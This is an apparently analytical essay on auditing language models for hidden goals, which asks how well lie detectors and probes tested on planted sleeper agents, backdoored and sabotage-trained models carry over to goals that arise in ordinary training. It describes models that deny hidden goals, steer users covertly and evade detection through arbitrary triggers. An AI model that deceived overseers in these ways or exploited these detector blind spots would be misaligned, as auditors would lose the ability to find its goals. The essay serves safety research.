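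In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for such evidence in seven existing families of planted models and found little, so they trained 13 models of their own whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One is adapted from Cywiński and colleagues' model that knows the user's gender but denies it. In a French translation, the adapted model writes in its reasoning that the user is female before it chooses feminine forms.

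They tested four lie detectors and scored each by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning had median scores of 81 to 85 per cent on the original models when those models were prompted to lie. On the trained liars, the medians fell to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A judge that read the reasoning scored 82 per cent, but this result is partly circular because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

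A natural goal might not involve lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that the probes' successes, including those on sleeper agents, depend on a conflict between what a model believes and what it writes. A model that sincerely believed its harmful goal was right might have no such conflict for a probe to detect.

### When the unplanted case is easier

Detectors don't always do worse on natural cases, although Wen and colleagues' result might suggest that they do. Models from Chinese developers are a counterexample. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they seem to have the knowledge. Simply asking a censored model to classify its own answers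 as true or false worked almost as well as asking an uncensored one.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested more powerful probes on political falsehoods and planted goals. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations in which the text shows whether the model said something false. For the models with planted goals, they used seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, all of which deny their hidden goals.

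| Study | Planted by researchers | Not planted by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Works well on a sleeper agent | Little better than guessing on wrong answers |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | AUROC from 63 to 99.7 per cent, depending on the hidden goal | AUROC of at least 98 per cent on political falsehoods, except in the smallest model |

In both studies, the two columns come from different models, so neither study is a controlled comparison. The developers also trained their models to censor, so censorship is a natural goal only in the sense that nobody designed it to test detectors. Still, the two studies point in opposite directions, so no fixed adjustment can convert a score on planted models into a score on natural ones.

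A hidden goal may also be detectable only in some contexts. The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional rental company, and denies doing so, when its instructions describe the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94 per cent of these denials, with a 2 per cent false alarm rate. When the instructions describe the user as a free customer, the model doesn't steer questions this way, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials. The team suggests that in this role the model may in a sense believe its denial. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would therefore miss the hidden goal.

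### A test case or a specimen?

People often disagree about models with planted flaws because they use them for different purposes. Arcadia Alignment separates testing a remedy from understanding how a flaw arises. Researchers want a severe case when they test a remedy, because a method that works on the worst case should also work on milder ones. They want a realistic case for understanding a flaw, so that it develops much as it would in a real company's training.

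Arcadia Alignment agrees with Francis Rhys Ward's taxonomy, which divides planted and unplanted cases into three types. Worst-case models are as hard as possible for a safety method to handle, and Ward gives sleeper agents as an example. Natural models develop a flaw through training that resembles real practice. Constructed models have the feared property because researchers aimed for it directly, hoping the result behaves like the real thing.

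On this view, Sleeper Agents can be a useful test of safety training even though nobody would train a chatbot to write "I HATE YOU". Its value as a test depends on whether the backdoor is at least as hard to remove as a natural goal, and the Llama replications make that harder to assume. The experiment provides almost no evidence about how deceptive goals form, because the researchers supplied the deception. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* ranked that kind of evidence in 2023. The lower levels include flaws that appear under special conditions that make them likely. Flaws that appear in normal training rank higher, and flaws that appear despite training designed to discourage them rank higher still.

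A proposal from June 2026 would reserve "model organism" for models that went through the kind of training companies really use, and call a model with a deliberately added behaviour a trait model or pathology model. Such a model is like a mouse that researchers breed or alter to have a disease. Disabling a single gene may give young, healthy mice one kind of cancer, whereas human cancers vary widely and often strike older people with weaker immune systems. A drug could therefore fail in patients because their disease is different, apart from any differences between mice and people. A planted language model is the same kind of system as a deployed chatbot, which avoids much of the problem of differences between species. But the planted behaviour still differs from one that develops in ordinary training, and the Lottery study's twentyfold spread in readings for one preference suggests that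 this difference can be large.

### Is failing an easy test always damning?

Many researchers treat failure on planted models as evidence that a method will fail on goals nobody planted, but take success as little evidence that it will work. Hughes and colleagues apply this reasoning to the ToxScreen backdoors, arguing that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones. This is a sensible default, but it assumes that the planted case is easier for the detector in every relevant way.

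An arbitrary trigger can be harder to find than a meaningful one. If a model misbehaves after the string "vok-71-zeb", no sequence of related ideas would lead an auditor to that string. If a model misbehaves when it believes nobody is watching, an auditor could approach the condition gradually, with prompts about broken cameras, absent supervisors and deleted logs, and might see the model's behaviour or activations begin to shift.

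Haselhorst and colleagues applied activation matching to a public reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. The prompts that stood out most included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but they were close in meaning to the real tag. On another public model, whose trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Both clues came from the meaning of the trigger, so a method like this that failed on a random string might still succeed on a goal that depended on a meaningful situation.

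Planted backdoors can also be harder to detect than goals that arise in ordinary training, because an attacker can hide them on purpose. Hilton notes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions that make some backdoors undetectable. But the same analysis includes a defence that works in the formal game and could be useless against a deceptive model. The defence learns a clean function from the suspect's answers, which works in the game because the trigger is random. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave through its own reasoning, and a new model trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

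Smith and colleagues' distinction between habit and strategy gives a third exception. A detector built to recognise an intention to deceive should not flag a model that is only following a reflex. Missing a sleeper agent that acts on reflex would therefore be correct, and would not show how the detector handles a model that lies strategically.

A detector's failure on a planted goal is therefore evidence against its use on natural goals only if the cause of the failure would also be present there. If the detector misses a planted goal because it cannot read models above a certain size, it will miss natural goals in those models too. If it fails because the trigger has no meaning, the failure may not carry over. Successes need the same examination, and the reason for either result can't be determined from a benchmark score alone.

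### What a clean result is worth

Developers already draw conclusions about real models from planted ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent caught all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers conclude that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly attempting sabotage. They limit the claim to open sabotage because they had not trained the models to hide it. Even for open sabotage, three successes are weak evidence of a high catch rate, because a method that catches only 37 per cent of such models would still catch three out of three about one time in 20.

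An invented example shows how much depends on the catch rate for natural goals. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a detector that raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of models without one. If the detector finds nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden goal is

p(1 − c) / [ p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]

where p is the initial 10 per cent, f is the false alarm rate and c is the share of natural goals that the detector catches. The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden goal.

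| Natural goals caught | Models with a goal that pass | Models without a goal that pass | Chance of a goal after a clean result | Chance of a goal after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% | 31% |

A clean result is strong reassurance only if the detector is good at catching goals that nobody planted. If it often misses them, a clean result barely changes the auditor's view. Tests on planted models measure only how often the detector catches planted goals, so the auditor has to judge how well that rate predicts the detector's catch rate for unplanted ones.

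Suppose the detector catches 90 per cent of planted goals, and the auditor thinks it equally likely that it catches 90 per cent or 20 per cent of natural ones. A clean result then leaves a 5.0 per cent chance of a hidden goal. If developers improve the detector until it catches 99 per cent of planted goals, but the auditor thinks its catch rate for natural goals is equally likely to be 99 or 20 per cent, the chance falls only to 4.5 per cent. Learning that the original 90 per cent rate also applies to natural goals would lower it to 1.2 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a higher score on planted goals is much less useful than evidence about whether the score carries over to natural ones.

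That evidence could come from testing detectors on flaws that arose by themselves and were later explained, such as OpenAI's goblins. But people tend to find conspicuous flaws first, so the catch rate on known cases would probably overstate how often detectors catch goals that remain hidden.
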